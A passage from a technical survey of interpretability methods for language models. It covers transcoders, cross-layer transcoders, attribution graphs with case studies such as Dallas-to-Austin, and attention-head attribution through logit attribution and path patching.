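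The split also holds for only one step at a time. On a path from $s$ through an intermediate feature $u$ to $t$, the contribution is $f_s\,(d_s^\top e_u)(d_u^\top e_t)$ if $u$ is active and zero otherwise. Ge and colleagues note that indirect effects are therefore not always linear. To find a circuit on a given prompt, Dunefsky and colleagues start from a target, compute the contribution of every earlier feature and head, keep the largest few, and repeat from each of those. They then merge the paths into one graph, counting shared segments once.

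The fixed factor is useful for questions that can't be answered from a single prompt. Suppose that on one prompt, a feature for Polish surnames helps to activate a later feature. Dunefsky and colleagues ask whether English surnames would also activate the later feature, and whether the Polish feature could ever be active without it. Sorting all earlier features by $d_s^\top e_t$ gives candidates for the first question. For the second, one can look for features with large negative weights. Ge and colleagues expect an upstream feature that activated the target once to do so again unless such opposing features are also present. But a large weight shows only what a source would contribute, so it has no practical importance if the source and target never occur in the same text.

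The same method can connect a feature directly to the vocabulary. Dunefsky and colleagues multiply $e_t$ by the embedding of every token to get what they call the feature's de-embedding, a list of how much each token would directly add to the feature's input. For one feature in the first MLP of GPT-2 small, the top entries were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", which suggested that the feature responds to Eastern European, mainly Polish, surnames.

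As an example of a path through attention, Ge and colleagues studied a feature in the second layer's attention output that is active inside square brackets. On a string with nested brackets, an opening-bracket feature in the first MLP contributed slightly more than 100% of the attention feature's activation after the first and second opening brackets, and 314% after the inner pair had closed. Contributions can exceed 100% because other features subtract from the activation, as a closing-bracket feature did here. On average, 83.8% of the opening-bracket feature's contribution passed through a single attention head.

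### An MLP that computes an absolute difference

An MLP with two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and one output, $|x_1 - x_2|$, shows how a fixed weight differs from a gradient. The derivative of the output with respect to $x_1$ is $+1$ at the point (2, 1) and $-1$ at the point (1, 2), so a gradient edge from $x_1$ to the output changes sign between these points. Averaging the derivative over both points gives zero, as if $x_1$ had no influence.

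A transcoder can represent the same function with two features:

$$f_A = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2), \qquad f_B = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1), \qquad \mathrm{TC}(x) = f_A + f_B$$

| Input | Gradient edge from $x_1$ to output | Weight from $x_1$ to A | Weight from $x_1$ to B | $f_A$ | $f_B$ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | +1 | +1 | −1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (1, 2) | −1 | +1 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

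The weights stay the same, and the input determines which feature is active. A researcher can read this dependence in the activations as "the first is larger" or "the second is larger".

In this example the two features are also the neurons that a ReLU MLP would use to compute the function, so analysing the neurons would have worked just as well. Dunefsky and colleagues claim that transcoders have an advantage when a function is spread over many neurons. An SAE feature on an MLP's output is typically a dense combination of neurons, so tracing it back means following each neuron through its own nonlinearity. A transcoder is meant to replace these neurons with a few features.

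It is less clear than it seemed in 2024 how often a transcoder is needed to find a small, faithful circuit in a real MLP. Arora and colleagues repeated their subject–verb agreement tests on Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, and circuits of neurons again came close to circuits of SAE features in size and faithfulness. Shabalin and Piotrowski also find that many transcoder features are near-copies of single neurons. Transcoders can still simplify the edges of a circuit, even one with few neurons. A neuron in a gated MLP multiplies two values read from the residual stream, so no fixed weight connects an earlier feature to the neuron's activation, whereas a ReLU transcoder of the same MLP provides a fixed weight.

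### The greater-than circuit

The main case study of Dunefsky and colleagues is about how GPT-2 small completes prompts such as "The war lasted from 1737 to 17", where the model should continue with a two-digit number above 37. In earlier work from 2023, Hanna, Liu and Variengien found that MLP 10, the second to last of the model's 12 MLPs (numbered from zero), was important for this behaviour, and analysed it neuron by neuron.

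Dunefsky and colleagues first ran their path search on a single prompt. It assigned high attribution to MLP 10 features that received their input through head 1 of layer 9, in agreement with the earlier analysis. They then generated all 100 prompts of the form "The war lasted from 17YY to 17" and picked the MLP 10 features whose activations varied most across them. Next, they looked for the features in the first MLP with the strongest connections to these through the same head. Those features had two-digit numbers among their top de-embedding tokens, whether they ranked connections by contribution on the prompts or by the fixed weights alone. The result from the weights alone is more surprising, because the weights contain no information about the task and only 100 of the more than 50,000 tokens in the vocabulary are two-digit numbers.

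Multiplying each feature's decoder direction by the model's output matrix gives the feature's direct effect on every logit. The three features with the most variable activations respond to years in certain ranges, raising the logits of later years and lowering those of earlier ones. MLP 10 might therefore compute the comparison using features that each cover a range of years and together cover the century.

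They also tested how many units this takes. They ranked the transcoder's features and the neurons of MLP 10 by variance, set all but the top $k$ to zero, and measured the total probability of years above YY minus that of the rest. With fewer than 24 units, the transcoder did better than the neurons, and a handful of features recovered most of the original model's performance. At about the 24th feature, the transcoder's performance dropped sharply. They traced the drop to one feature that raises all years about equally, and also plotted the results without it.

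The study supports the method, but in a favourable setting. Researchers already knew which MLP and which head to examine, and the test used only one sentence template. Even the full transcoder did not match the original MLP's performance. Ranking by variance may also put the neurons at a disadvantage, since a neuron can vary a lot without mattering to the answer. The bad feature was left out only after the results were known, but the drop it caused does show that a feature can respond strongly to the prompts and still harm the behaviour it seems to be part of.

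### Guessing a feature's meaning from its circuit

Someone who already knows what a feature means will easily find a circuit that fits. To guard against this, Dunefsky and colleagues ran nine blind case studies on randomly chosen features in the ninth layer of GPT-2 small. They could use the weights and compute circuits on prompts, but could not see the text of any prompt. They wrote down a hypothesis about each feature before looking at the texts that activated it most.

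Researchers examined a transcoder feature that was strongly active at position 37 of a prompt hidden from them. Its circuit included contributions from two first-layer features at the same position whose de-embeddings were semicolons. Attention heads carried contributions from a feature for years at position 36, a feature for surnames at position 35 and a feature for opening parentheses at position 31. The researchers guessed that the feature at position 37 detects semicolons in academic citations, and the prompt did contain "(Poeck, 1969; Rinn, 1984)".

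First-layer features often stand for single words, so a circuit that includes them can reveal much of the hidden text. In seven of the nine studies, the researchers therefore also hid from themselves which first-layer features were active on the prompt. They counted five of their nine guesses as right, two as mostly right and two as wrong. One of the five correct guesses was that the feature would be largely uninterpretable. Of the two wrong guesses, one was that a feature responded to biology as a subject of study, but it also responded to chemistry, psychology and economics. The other was that a feature responded to phrases like "with a total estimated …", but it depended on a much looser local context. Many attention heads contributed to that feature, and the researchers found paths through attention harder to interpret in general.

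From the circuit, the researchers inferred that a feature responds to past-tense synonyms of "to catch". They were mostly right, but the feature responds only to "caught", and mainly when the word is a participle. In the original model, its activation was 19.97 on "He was caught" and 0.81 on "He caught the ball". With transcoders in place of all the earlier MLPs, the values were 16.45 and 9.00. The transcoders had lost much of a grammatical distinction present in the original model, so no circuit built from them could have explained the feature fully. The citation feature's activation on two short test citations also fell, from about 12 to about 5. Errors can build up in this way when many MLPs are replaced at once, and a good score for a single transcoder does not rule this out.

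### Comparisons with sparse autoencoders

Several studies compare transcoders with SAEs, but nearly always with SAEs trained on the MLP's output. Such an SAE reconstructs what one MLP adds to the residual stream, not the stream itself. The comparison is fair in one respect, because both dictionaries approximate the same vector, but it doesn't show how transcoders compare with the residual-stream SAEs used in much other work.

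Dunefsky and colleagues trained transcoders and SAEs on GPT-2 small, Pythia-410M and Pythia-1.4B, using dictionaries 32 times as wide as the residual stream and several L1 penalties for each model. They then measured how much the model's prediction loss rose when they replaced the MLP's output with that of the transcoder or SAE. At a given L0, transcoders did as well as SAEs or better on all three models, and the gap seemed to grow with model size. However, they acknowledge that they tuned the learning rate on transcoders and used the same one for the SAEs.

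To test interpretability, *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* switches to an SAE trained on MLP inputs, because a feature's activation depends only on its encoder and a transcoder's encoder reads the MLP's input. That input is the residual stream after normalisation, so of the paper's tests, this one comes closest to a comparison with a residual-stream SAE. The researchers took 50 random features from a transcoder and 50 from an SAE at layer 15 of Pythia-410M. The transcoder had an L0 of 44.04 and a loss of 3.35 nats, and the SAE had an L0 of 47.85 and a loss of 3.36 nats. The researchers shuffled the features and judged each from the texts that activated it most, without knowing its source. They judged 41 transcoder features and 38 SAE features interpretable, with 8 uncertain in each group. The difference of three features is too small to favour either. Sixteen of the interpretable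 SAE features seemed to respond to a single token regardless of context, compared with six for the transcoder.

Google DeepMind got the opposite result on loss when it trained transcoders on the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model for the first Gemma Scope suite in 2024. At a fixed L0, the transcoders raised the model's loss more than SAEs on the MLP outputs did. The researchers suggest that transcoders may struggle with gated MLPs, which GPT-2 lacks, or that JumpReLU and other training improvements help SAEs more than transcoders.

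The largest comparison is by Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*. They trained SAEs on MLP outputs, plain transcoders, and skip transcoders, which add a linear path around the features. All are TopK dictionaries with $k$ active features per token. To score interpretability, they had Llama 3.1 70B write a description of each feature from 40 examples, then use that description in three tasks. In detection, the model predicts which passages activate the feature. In fuzzing, it judges whether the highlighted tokens are the ones that activate the feature. In simulation, it predicts the activation at each token. Each cell below gives the SAE, plain transcoder and skip transcoder in that order, with a dash for values the paper does not report.

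| Model | Features | $k$ | Loss increase (%) | Detection (%) | Fuzzing (%) | Simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 32,768 | 32 | 1.10 / 1.23 / 0.73 | 70.2 / 78.7 / 80.9 | 74.6 / 85.4 / 86.4 | 0.28 / 0.46 / 0.47 |
| Pythia-160M | 32,768 | 64 | 0.79 / 1.46 / 0.59 | 67.2 / 77.5 / 81.1 | 71.8 / 83.7 / 86.9 | 0.30 / – / 0.42 |
| Pythia-410M | 65,536 | 32 | 0.49 / – / 0.43 | 72.7 / – / 83.8 | 78.4 / – / 89.5 | 0.35 / – / 0.51 |
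| Llama 3.2 1B | 131,072 | 32 | 1.50 / – / 1.00 | 71.7 / – / 79.4 | 77.2 / – / 85.7 | 0.34 / – / 0.44 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 131,072 | 32 | 1.60 / – / 0.53 | 75.8 / – / 79.6 | 80.5 / – / 84.6 | 0.35 / – / 0.44 |

Both plain and skip transcoders have clearly higher interpretability scores than the SAEs, but only the skip transcoder raises the loss less than the SAEs do. The plain transcoder raised the loss more than the SAE in both tests on Pythia-160M, which agrees with the DeepMind result. Pythia's MLPs are not gated, so gating can't fully explain that result. A more likely explanation is that newer methods of enforcing sparsity, TopK here and JumpReLU at DeepMind, have helped SAEs more than transcoders, although the studies differ in many other details. The plain transcoder also did worse with 64 active features than with 32, even though more features should improve the fit, so these runs may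 not be very reliable.

The interpretability gap may also come partly from the encoders' different inputs. In Paulo and colleagues' comparison, the SAEs encoded the MLP's output, while the transcoders encoded its input. When Dunefsky and colleagues gave both encoders the same input, they found almost no difference in interpretability. Their test was much smaller and used human judgement, so it does not refute the later result. But it leaves open how much of the transcoders' advantage comes from modelling the MLP's computation.

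Transcoders and SAEs are closer on measures other than readability. Paulo and colleagues found that features from both performed similarly when used to classify text. Feature absorption, where lower scores are better, varied widely between layers. In Llama, the SAE scored 80.7 and the skip transcoder 4.7 at the first layer, but at layer 14 the SAE scored 0.1 and the skip transcoder 52.0.

All these tests lack a list of the true features. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) provides one by building a model whose MLP output is a sum of a few known vectors, one for each active neuron. A transcoder had a normalised error 3.8 times lower than an SAE trained on the MLP's output. The transcoder direction closest to each true vector also had, on average, a 52.6% higher cosine similarity to it than the closest SAE direction did. This is direct evidence that predicting the output from the input can recover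 the units of a computation better than decomposing the output alone. But this model's MLP already has the sparse form that a transcoder assumes, and an ordinary MLP may not.

### The skip connection

The skip transcoder of Paulo and colleagues has the form

$$\mathrm{TC}(x) = W_{dec}\,\mathrm{TopK}(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc}) + W_{skip}\,x + b_{dec}$$

The extra term addresses a limit on what a few active features can do. While the set $S$ of active features stays the same, the Jacobian of a plain transcoder is

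$$J = \sum_{k \in S} d_k\, e_k^\top$$

whose rank is at most the number of features in $S$. With 32 active features, the output can respond to small changes of the input in at most 32 independent directions. An ordinary MLP can respond in far more. For example, suppose that part of what an MLP does is to shrink its input slightly, adding $-0.1x$ to the stream. In a stream with 768 dimensions, a plain transcoder would need 768 active features at every token to reproduce that exactly, even though a single matrix describes it. The skip connection adds $W_{skip}$ to the Jacobian, so it can handle such linear behaviour and leave the features to model the rest. Training starts with $W_{dec}$ and $W_{skip}$ at zero and $b_{dec}$ at the MLP's average output.

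Edges keep their fixed weights, because the new path is linear. Suppose that a source and a target lie on either side of one MLP with a skip transcoder. With normalisation constants left out, the weight between them becomes

$$e_t^\top\,(I + W_{skip})\,d_s$$

and each further MLP in between adds another factor of the same form. Part of the connection now passes through a dense matrix, and no feature describes what the matrix does. Paulo and colleagues expect this not to hinder circuit discovery, but they ran no circuit experiments and left the analysis of $W_{skip}$ to later work. A lower loss from a skip transcoder is thus partly due to a component that its features don't explain.

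The size of this effect is hard to judge from the results on Gemma. Across four layers, the skip transcoders explained 67% to 82% of the variance in the MLP's output and the SAEs only 17% to 22%. The differences were far smaller on Pythia-160M, where at layer 10 an SAE explained 86.5%, a plain transcoder 84.4% and a skip transcoder 88.8%. The Gemma SAEs were therefore unusually poor, and the skip transcoder's large advantage there may be due as much to this weak baseline as to the skip connection.

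Paulo and colleagues recommend that anyone training dictionaries for several layers consider transcoders instead of residual-stream SAEs, to save compute. Dictionaries for neighbouring MLPs learn different features, but SAEs at neighbouring points of the residual stream learn very similar ones, because most of the stream's content carries over from one layer to the next. Paulo and colleagues did not test transcoders directly against residual-stream SAEs. The increases in loss that the two cause would be hard to compare, because a single transcoder can only distort what one MLP adds to the stream, while a residual-stream SAE can distort the whole stream.

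## Cross-layer transcoders and attribution graphs

With one transcoder per MLP, a researcher can trace a computation through the whole model, but the paths are often long and repetitive. Ameisen and colleagues gave an 18-layer research model the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:" and found a path of length seven made up entirely of features for Copenhagen. A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) can represent such a path with a single feature that writes to many layers.

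### Why similar features recur

In many models, the residual stream grows roughly exponentially in length from layer to layer, and every component divides the stream by its size before reading it. An early layer's output therefore fades as the stream grows. If an early MLP adds a vector of length 1 to a stream of length 10, the vector's relative length falls from 10% to 2.5% by the time the stream reaches length 40. Ameisen and colleagues infer that a model must keep amplifying any information that later layers use. A per-layer transcoder has to reproduce whatever its own MLP writes, so if seven MLPs amplify the same information, each of their seven transcoders must have a feature for it.

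### One encoder and many decoders

A CLT feature has one encoder, which reads the residual stream at the feature's own layer. It has a separate decoder for the MLP output of that layer and of every later one. Write $x^\ell$ for the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and $y^\ell$ for the output of the MLP there. The activations and the reconstruction are

$$a^\ell = \mathrm{JumpReLU}\big(W_{enc}^\ell\, x^\ell\big), \qquad \hat{y}^\ell = \sum_{\ell' \le \ell} W_{dec}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

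The features of all layers up to $\ell$ thus share the work of reconstructing one MLP's output. Training minimises a single loss for the whole model:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_\ell \lVert \hat{y}^\ell - y^\ell \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_\ell \sum_i \tanh\!\big(c\, \lVert W_{dec,i}^\ell \rVert\, a_i^\ell\big)$$

Here $W_{dec,i}^\ell$ is the concatenation of all of feature $i$'s decoder vectors, and $\lambda$ and $c$ are constants. The tanh is zero for an inactive feature and levels off at 1 for a strongly active one, so the penalty is roughly $\lambda$ times the number of active features. Seven per-layer features that amplify the same information would incur a penalty of up to $7\lambda$, while one CLT feature that writes to all seven layers incurs at most $\lambda$. Merging the seven features into one can therefore reduce the penalty.

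The extra decoders increase the compute needed to train a CLT. A model with 17 MLPs needs 153 decoder matrices instead of 17. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a CLT with 2 million features for the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 would take about 210 hours on one H100 GPU, and training one with 5 million features for the 9-billion-parameter version would take about 3,844 hours. With equal training compute, they found CLTs as good as per-layer transcoders or better, depending on the measure, because a CLT needs fewer features in total. Their largest CLT for the 18-layer model has 10 million features, an L0 of 88 and a normalised reconstruction error of about 11.5%. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a CLT with 30 million features has an L0 of 235 and an error of 21.7%.

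Some layers are much harder to reconstruct than others. Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer TopK*, trained CLTs on Qwen3-8B-Base, which has 36 layers. With exactly ten active features in every layer, the FVU was about 5–12% in the first few layers and over 40% in layers 15 to 19. They then selected the 360 active features per token from all layers together, so the number in each layer could vary. Layer 16 averaged 14.4 active features and the last layer only 0.9, partly because earlier features already write to the last layers. The average FVU fell only slightly, from 27.6% to 27.1%. A JumpReLU version had a higher FVU of 32.2% with 452 active features, and 41% of its features never fired during the check. But that version used a different sparsity penalty from the tanh above, so the comparison doesn't show that the original recipe has the same problem.

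### Building a graph for one prompt

The first step is to replace the MLP outputs with the CLT's reconstructions, which gives the replacement model. This model can run on any text, but its errors build up. Even the best replacement for the 18-layer model chose the same next token as the original on only half of the test prompts. To study a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues therefore run the original model on it, record the error term $y^\ell - \hat{y}^\ell$ at every layer and position, and add these terms to the reconstructions as constants. They also freeze the attention patterns and normalisation divisors. The resulting local replacement model matches the original exactly on this prompt, and its only remaining nonlinearities are the features' thresholds.

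The nodes of the attribution graph are the prompt's token embeddings, the active features, the error terms and the likeliest next tokens. An edge from feature $s$ to feature $t$ has the weight

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} \big(W_{dec,s}^{\ell_s \to \ell}\big)^{\!\top} J_{\ell \to \ell_t}\, W_{enc,t}^{\ell_t}$$

where $J$ collects all paths through residual connections and frozen attention from the place where $s$ writes to the place where $t$ reads. The sum is there because $s$ writes at several layers. Suppose a layer-3 feature is active at 2, and its decoders for layers 3, 4 and 5 match the encoder of a layer-6 feature with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The edge is then 2 × 1.0 = 2. A layer-5 feature with the same encoder would receive only the first two contributions, so its edge would be 1.6.

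In practice, software places the target's encoder vector at the point where the target reads the stream, then runs one backward pass with gradients blocked at the MLPs, attention patterns and divisors. The dot products of the resulting gradient with each earlier node's output give all the edges into that target. For Qwen-3 models, *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* reports times from a few seconds for the smallest model to a minute or two for the 14-billion-parameter model.

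Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the last step is pruning. Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of every edge and rescale the edges into each node so that they sum to 1. If the matrix $A$ now holds these shares, $A^2$ gives the influence along paths of two edges, $A^3$ along paths of three, and so on. The total influence of each node on each other node is

$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$$

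By default, pruning keeps the nodes that account for about 80% of the influence on the output, then the edges that account for about 98% of the influence in the remaining graph. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one in 500 edges. A person then reads the texts that activate each remaining feature, labels the feature, and groups features that play the same role on this prompt into "supernodes".

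### What the two scores measure

Two scores measure how much a graph relies on features rather than error terms. The replacement score is the probability that a random walk backwards from the output token ends at a prompt token rather than an error term. At each node, the walk picks an incoming edge with a probability equal to that edge's share of the node's input. It ends when it reaches a prompt token or an error term, since these have no inputs. The completeness score is the average share of a node's input that does not come from error terms, with nodes weighted by their influence on the output. In a pruned graph, the removed nodes count as errors.

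If a chain runs from a token through two features to the output, and each node after the token gets 20% of its input from error terms, completeness is 0.8. The replacement score is 0.8³, or about 0.51, because a path must avoid error terms at three nodes. If one feature replaced both, the replacement score would rise to 0.64 and completeness would stay at 0.8. Published graphs follow this pattern. For one prompt that Ameisen and colleagues present as representative, the replacement score was 0.61 for the CLT graph and 0.37 for the per-layer transcoder graph, while completeness was 0.80 and 0.78. On another prompt, the average path was 2.3 edges long with the CLT and 3.7 with per-layer transcoders.

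A graph can therefore have a high completeness score even though most of its paths never reach the prompt. If the chain above had ten steps, about nine in ten walks would end at an error term. The replacement score reflects this, but it is higher for graphs with short paths, even if the original model takes more steps than the graph contains.

Neither score measures whether anyone can understand the nodes. Shabalin and Piotrowski point out that a graph made of all the model's MLP neurons has a replacement score of 1.0, because neurons leave no error. The scores also don't measure whether the original model uses the mechanism in the graph, since both come entirely from the local replacement model. Both use the size of each edge but not its sign, so influences that cancel each other out still count in full.

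Simplified diagrams in publications have usually not been scored. Ameisen and colleagues deliberately leave them unscored because the diagrams omit necessary but uninteresting features, such as "this is a math problem". *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) reports that Neuronpedia computes both scores for a user's own diagram, counting only the features the user has grouped.

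### Dallas, Texas, Austin

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. In one example, the model completes the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It might reach this answer in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to its capital, or it might have memorised a link between the two cities.

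"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" computes an attribution graph for the output "Austin" on the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", then prunes the graph and groups related features. "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, while features for the word "capital" activate features that promote naming a capital. Both paths lead to features that promote "Austin". The graph also contains a direct path from "Dallas" to "Austin" that bypasses "Texas", so the model uses both two-step reasoning and a direct association.

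To test this in the original model, they clamped each group of features in turn to a negative multiple of its normal activation. Inhibiting "Dallas" weakened the "Texas" and "say Austin" features but hardly affected the "say a capital" features, and the model named other state capitals. Inhibiting "capital" weakened "say a capital" and left "Texas" almost unchanged. When they inhibited "say a capital", the model completed the prompt with something other than a capital.

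A more specific test swapped the Texas features for California ones, which were found by running the same analysis on a prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas". Inhibiting the Texas group and activating the California group on the Dallas prompt made the model answer "Sacramento". Other swaps also worked, although features for places that are not U.S. states sometimes had to be activated more strongly.

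Lindsey and colleagues fixed their labels and groups before measuring any effects, so they could not adjust the groups to fit the results. But some of the agreement is automatic, because their clamping method guarantees that direct effects on features before a chosen layer match the graph. A drop in "Texas" after inhibiting "Dallas" may therefore be weak evidence. They regard changes in the model's output, such as the switch to "Sacramento", as the most important evidence.

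Hanna and colleagues reproduced the result on Gemma-2-2B with a CLT of 2.5 million features. In layers 16 to 21, they multiplied the activations of the Texas features by −4 and set the California features to 10 times their value on the Oakland prompt. This changed the probabilities of the top answers to the prompt "The state containing Dallas has its capital in".

| Next token | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
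| Austin | 0.441 | 0.087 |
| Sacramento | not in top five | 0.303 |
| San | not in top five | 0.112 |

The same intermediate step appears in a much smaller model from another company, so it is unlikely to be a quirk of one CLT. But the interventions change the features strongly, so they are better evidence that features for a state can control the answer than of how much the unaltered answer depends on them.

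### What the graph leaves out

In the Gemma graph, the Texas features are active at the word "Dallas", but the model has to predict the capital at the end of the prompt, so an attention head must carry the information there. The graph includes the resulting edge but doesn't show why the head attended to "Dallas", because attention patterns are frozen.

Leaving attention scores unexplained matters little if the MLPs do the interesting computation, but on other prompts it leaves out the whole explanation. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after "Aunt". Models complete it with "Sally" by attending to the word that followed "Aunt" the first time. The graph shows only that "Sally" in the text led to "Sally" in the output. In a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, the graph traces the answer "B" back to features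 for the letter B in the list of options and leaves out how the model recognised 1945 as correct. Explaining such cases requires attributing the attention scores to features.

Attribution graphs also omit inactive features. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, features for familiar names suppress "can't answer" features. Explaining why the model answers a question about a familiar person requires knowing why the "can't answer" features are inactive, but a graph of active features doesn't include them. Ameisen and colleagues found these features by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin". Error terms can also hide a mechanism. When a user disguised a request for malware with scrambled capitals and spelling, almost every node on the disguised words was an error term, so the researchers couldn't trace what had triggered the refusal.

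Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their published cases come from that quarter, and they add that even these capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The figure is the developers' own informal estimate, and they don't define "satisfying", so another group could arrive at quite a different number. Even as a rough estimate, it means that a published graph is evidence about one prompt and gives little indication of how well the method would work on the next.

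### Open tools and per-layer alternatives

Anthropic has not released its CLTs, so outside researchers depend on openly released ones. Given a model, a set of transcoders and a prompt, the circuit-tracer library of Hanna and colleagues computes and prunes the attribution graph. It also displays the graph for labelling and lets users test it by clamping features, but it does not train transcoders. At its release in 2025, the library came with CLTs for Gemma-2-2B and a 1-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, and with per-layer transcoders for both models and for Qwen-3 models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Neuronpedia runs the library in a browser for Gemma-2-2B and Qwen-3 4B.

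In *CLT-Forge*, Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) provide a training library that spreads a CLT's features over several GPUs and compresses the stored activations. They trained a CLT with 65,536 features in each of Llama-3.2-1B's 16 layers in 17 hours on eight H100s. They report replacement scores of about 0.8 and completeness of about 0.95 on that model and GPT-2, even though the CLTs explain only 70–80% of the variance in the MLP outputs. The graphs can therefore look nearly complete even when the CLT misses a sizeable part of the activations. They also tried training directly for a higher replacement score, but the results were unstable. Zhuo and colleagues have since released their CLT for Qwen3-8B-Base.

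Apart from the sum over decoders, the procedure works equally well with per-layer transcoders, which take less compute to train and less space to store. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses them for Gemma-3-4b-it, a model that takes images as well as text. Shabalin and Piotrowski built graphs from MLP neurons instead, and compared their replacement scores with those of transcoders on 30 prompts, with between 10 and 100 active units. The Gemma Scope transcoders scored higher than the neurons, but TopK transcoders did not.

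### Planning for the next word but one

The Qwen-3 transcoders made it possible to compare graphs across model sizes. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen ask whether models prepare for a word before they reach it. They count a feature as evidence of planning only if it causes the model to produce both a particular word later and a context that fits that word. Being able to predict the later word from the model's activations is not enough, because a model that always outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 would pass that test without planning.

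The main task uses sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is". The natural answer is "accountant", so the model should first output "an". The dataset has 458 such descriptions of professions and objects. Claude 4 Sonnet generated them, and the researchers filtered them by hand, rewriting them where necessary. A second set has 360 subtraction sentences, which need "is" if one animal remains and "are" otherwise, and a third has 411 Spanish descriptions that need "el" or "la".

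All the models handled "a" well. The two smallest, with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, never chose "an", and of the five models with transcoders only the largest, with 14 billion, got more than 80% of the "an" cases right. On the subtraction sentences, models with 8 billion parameters or more made no mistakes. The smaller ones could do the arithmetic but did not use the answer in time, and wrote phrases like "there are 1 dog". Results were worse on the Spanish task, where no model got more than about 60% of the "la" cases right and few planning features were active.

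In the 14-billion-parameter model's graph for the accountant sentence, features for accounting activate features that raise the probability of "an". To test this across the dataset, Hanna and Ameisen selected features that were active on the last word of the prompt and either promoted the planned word or were active on it in at least five of their ten top texts. Setting these features to zero made correct "an" answers less likely. Multiplying them by five where a model had failed made "an" much more likely, including in the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, which suggests that these models already have an early form of the mechanism. Neither change had much effect on sentences that need "a", the more common article. Multiplying randomly chosen active features did not help.

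A feature for "accountant" might promote "an" directly. Repeating the interventions with all other features frozen, so that only direct effects remained, made the effects much weaker. This supports the indirect route in the graph, which clamping alone does not necessarily confirm.

Choosing "an" would require no planning if the model treated "an accountant" as a single unit. Hanna and Ameisen reply to this objection that the same mechanism appears in "there is 1 dog", where a fixed unit is much less plausible. That answers the objection for the subtraction task, but in both tasks the planned word comes immediately after the word it affects. On rhyming couplets, where planning would have to span a line, even the 14-billion-parameter model rarely adapted the earlier words to the coming rhyme.

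## Attention-head attribution

An attribution graph treats attention heads as frozen channels between features, whereas attention-head attribution uses the heads themselves as the units of explanation. It doesn't train a replacement for any part of the model, so there is no reconstruction error, and every head it credits exists in the model. GPT-2 small, the model studied in the best-known work, has 12 layers of 12 heads, so there are only 144 heads to score.

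An attribution score can measure a head's direct effect or its total effect. The direct effect is what the head's output vector adds to the logits by itself. The total effect also includes how that output changes the logits through later heads and MLPs.

### Direct logit attribution

With the last normalisation divisor fixed, each logit is a sum of contributions from the model's components. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, use this to define the direct effect of a component $i$. With the divisor written out, it is

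$$\mathrm{DE}_i = \frac{1}{\sigma}\, u^\top c_i$$

where $c_i$ is the vector that the component wrote at the last position, $\sigma$ is the divisor, and $u$ is the row of the output matrix for the token of interest. To compare two possible answers, $u$ is the difference between their rows.

Suppose a stream has two dimensions and $u = (2, -1)$ is the direction for "Mary" minus "John". The embedding writes (0, 1), a head writes (3, 1) and an MLP writes (1, 2). The stream is then (4, 4), and its root-mean-square size is 4. The direct effects are −0.25 for the embedding, 1.25 for the head and 0 for the MLP, which add up to the full logit difference of 1.

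A single forward pass gives the direct effect of every head. But the method doesn't count a head's influence through later components, so a head that only affects where another head attends can score close to zero.

### Activation patching and path patching

Activation patching measures the total effect. A researcher runs the model on a prompt $a$ and on a similar prompt $a'$ with a different answer, then repeats one of the runs with a single head's output taken from the other. Everything after the head recomputes. If $Y$ is the logit difference, the two directions of the experiment are, in the notation of Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026), in *Slaying the Hydra*,

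$$\mathrm{NIE}_h = Y(a) - Y\big(a, h(a')\big), \qquad \mathrm{PIE}_h = Y\big(a', h(a)\big) - Y(a')$$

Noising measures how much of the behaviour disappears when a head gets the wrong value. Denoising measures how much returns when only that head gets the right one. The results can be quite different. If either of two heads is enough to produce a logit difference of 3, noising one of them has no effect, while denoising one restores all 3. If both heads are necessary, noising either one removes all 3, and denoising either one restores nothing.

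Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, introduced path patching to measure one route at a time, from a sender head to a chosen receiver. The receiver can be the query, key or value input of another head, or the final residual stream. The procedure takes four runs:

1. An ordinary run on the original prompt records all activations.
2. Another records them on the altered prompt.
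3. A run on the original prompt gives the sender its altered value and holds every other head at its original value, while MLPs and normalisation recompute. This shows what the receiver's input would be if only this route had changed.
4. A last run on the original prompt inserts that input at the receiver and lets everything after it recompute.

The change in the logit difference measures the route's importance. The sender's effect on the receiver is direct in that it does not pass through other heads, but it can pass through MLPs.

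### Gradient approximations

Attribution patching, the gradient shortcut that Marks and colleagues tried on features, also avoids a separate run for every head. It extends to edges, the connections through which one component reads another's output. Edge attribution patching (EAP) scores the edge from $u$ to $v$ as

$$(u' - u)^\top\, \nabla_{v}\, m$$

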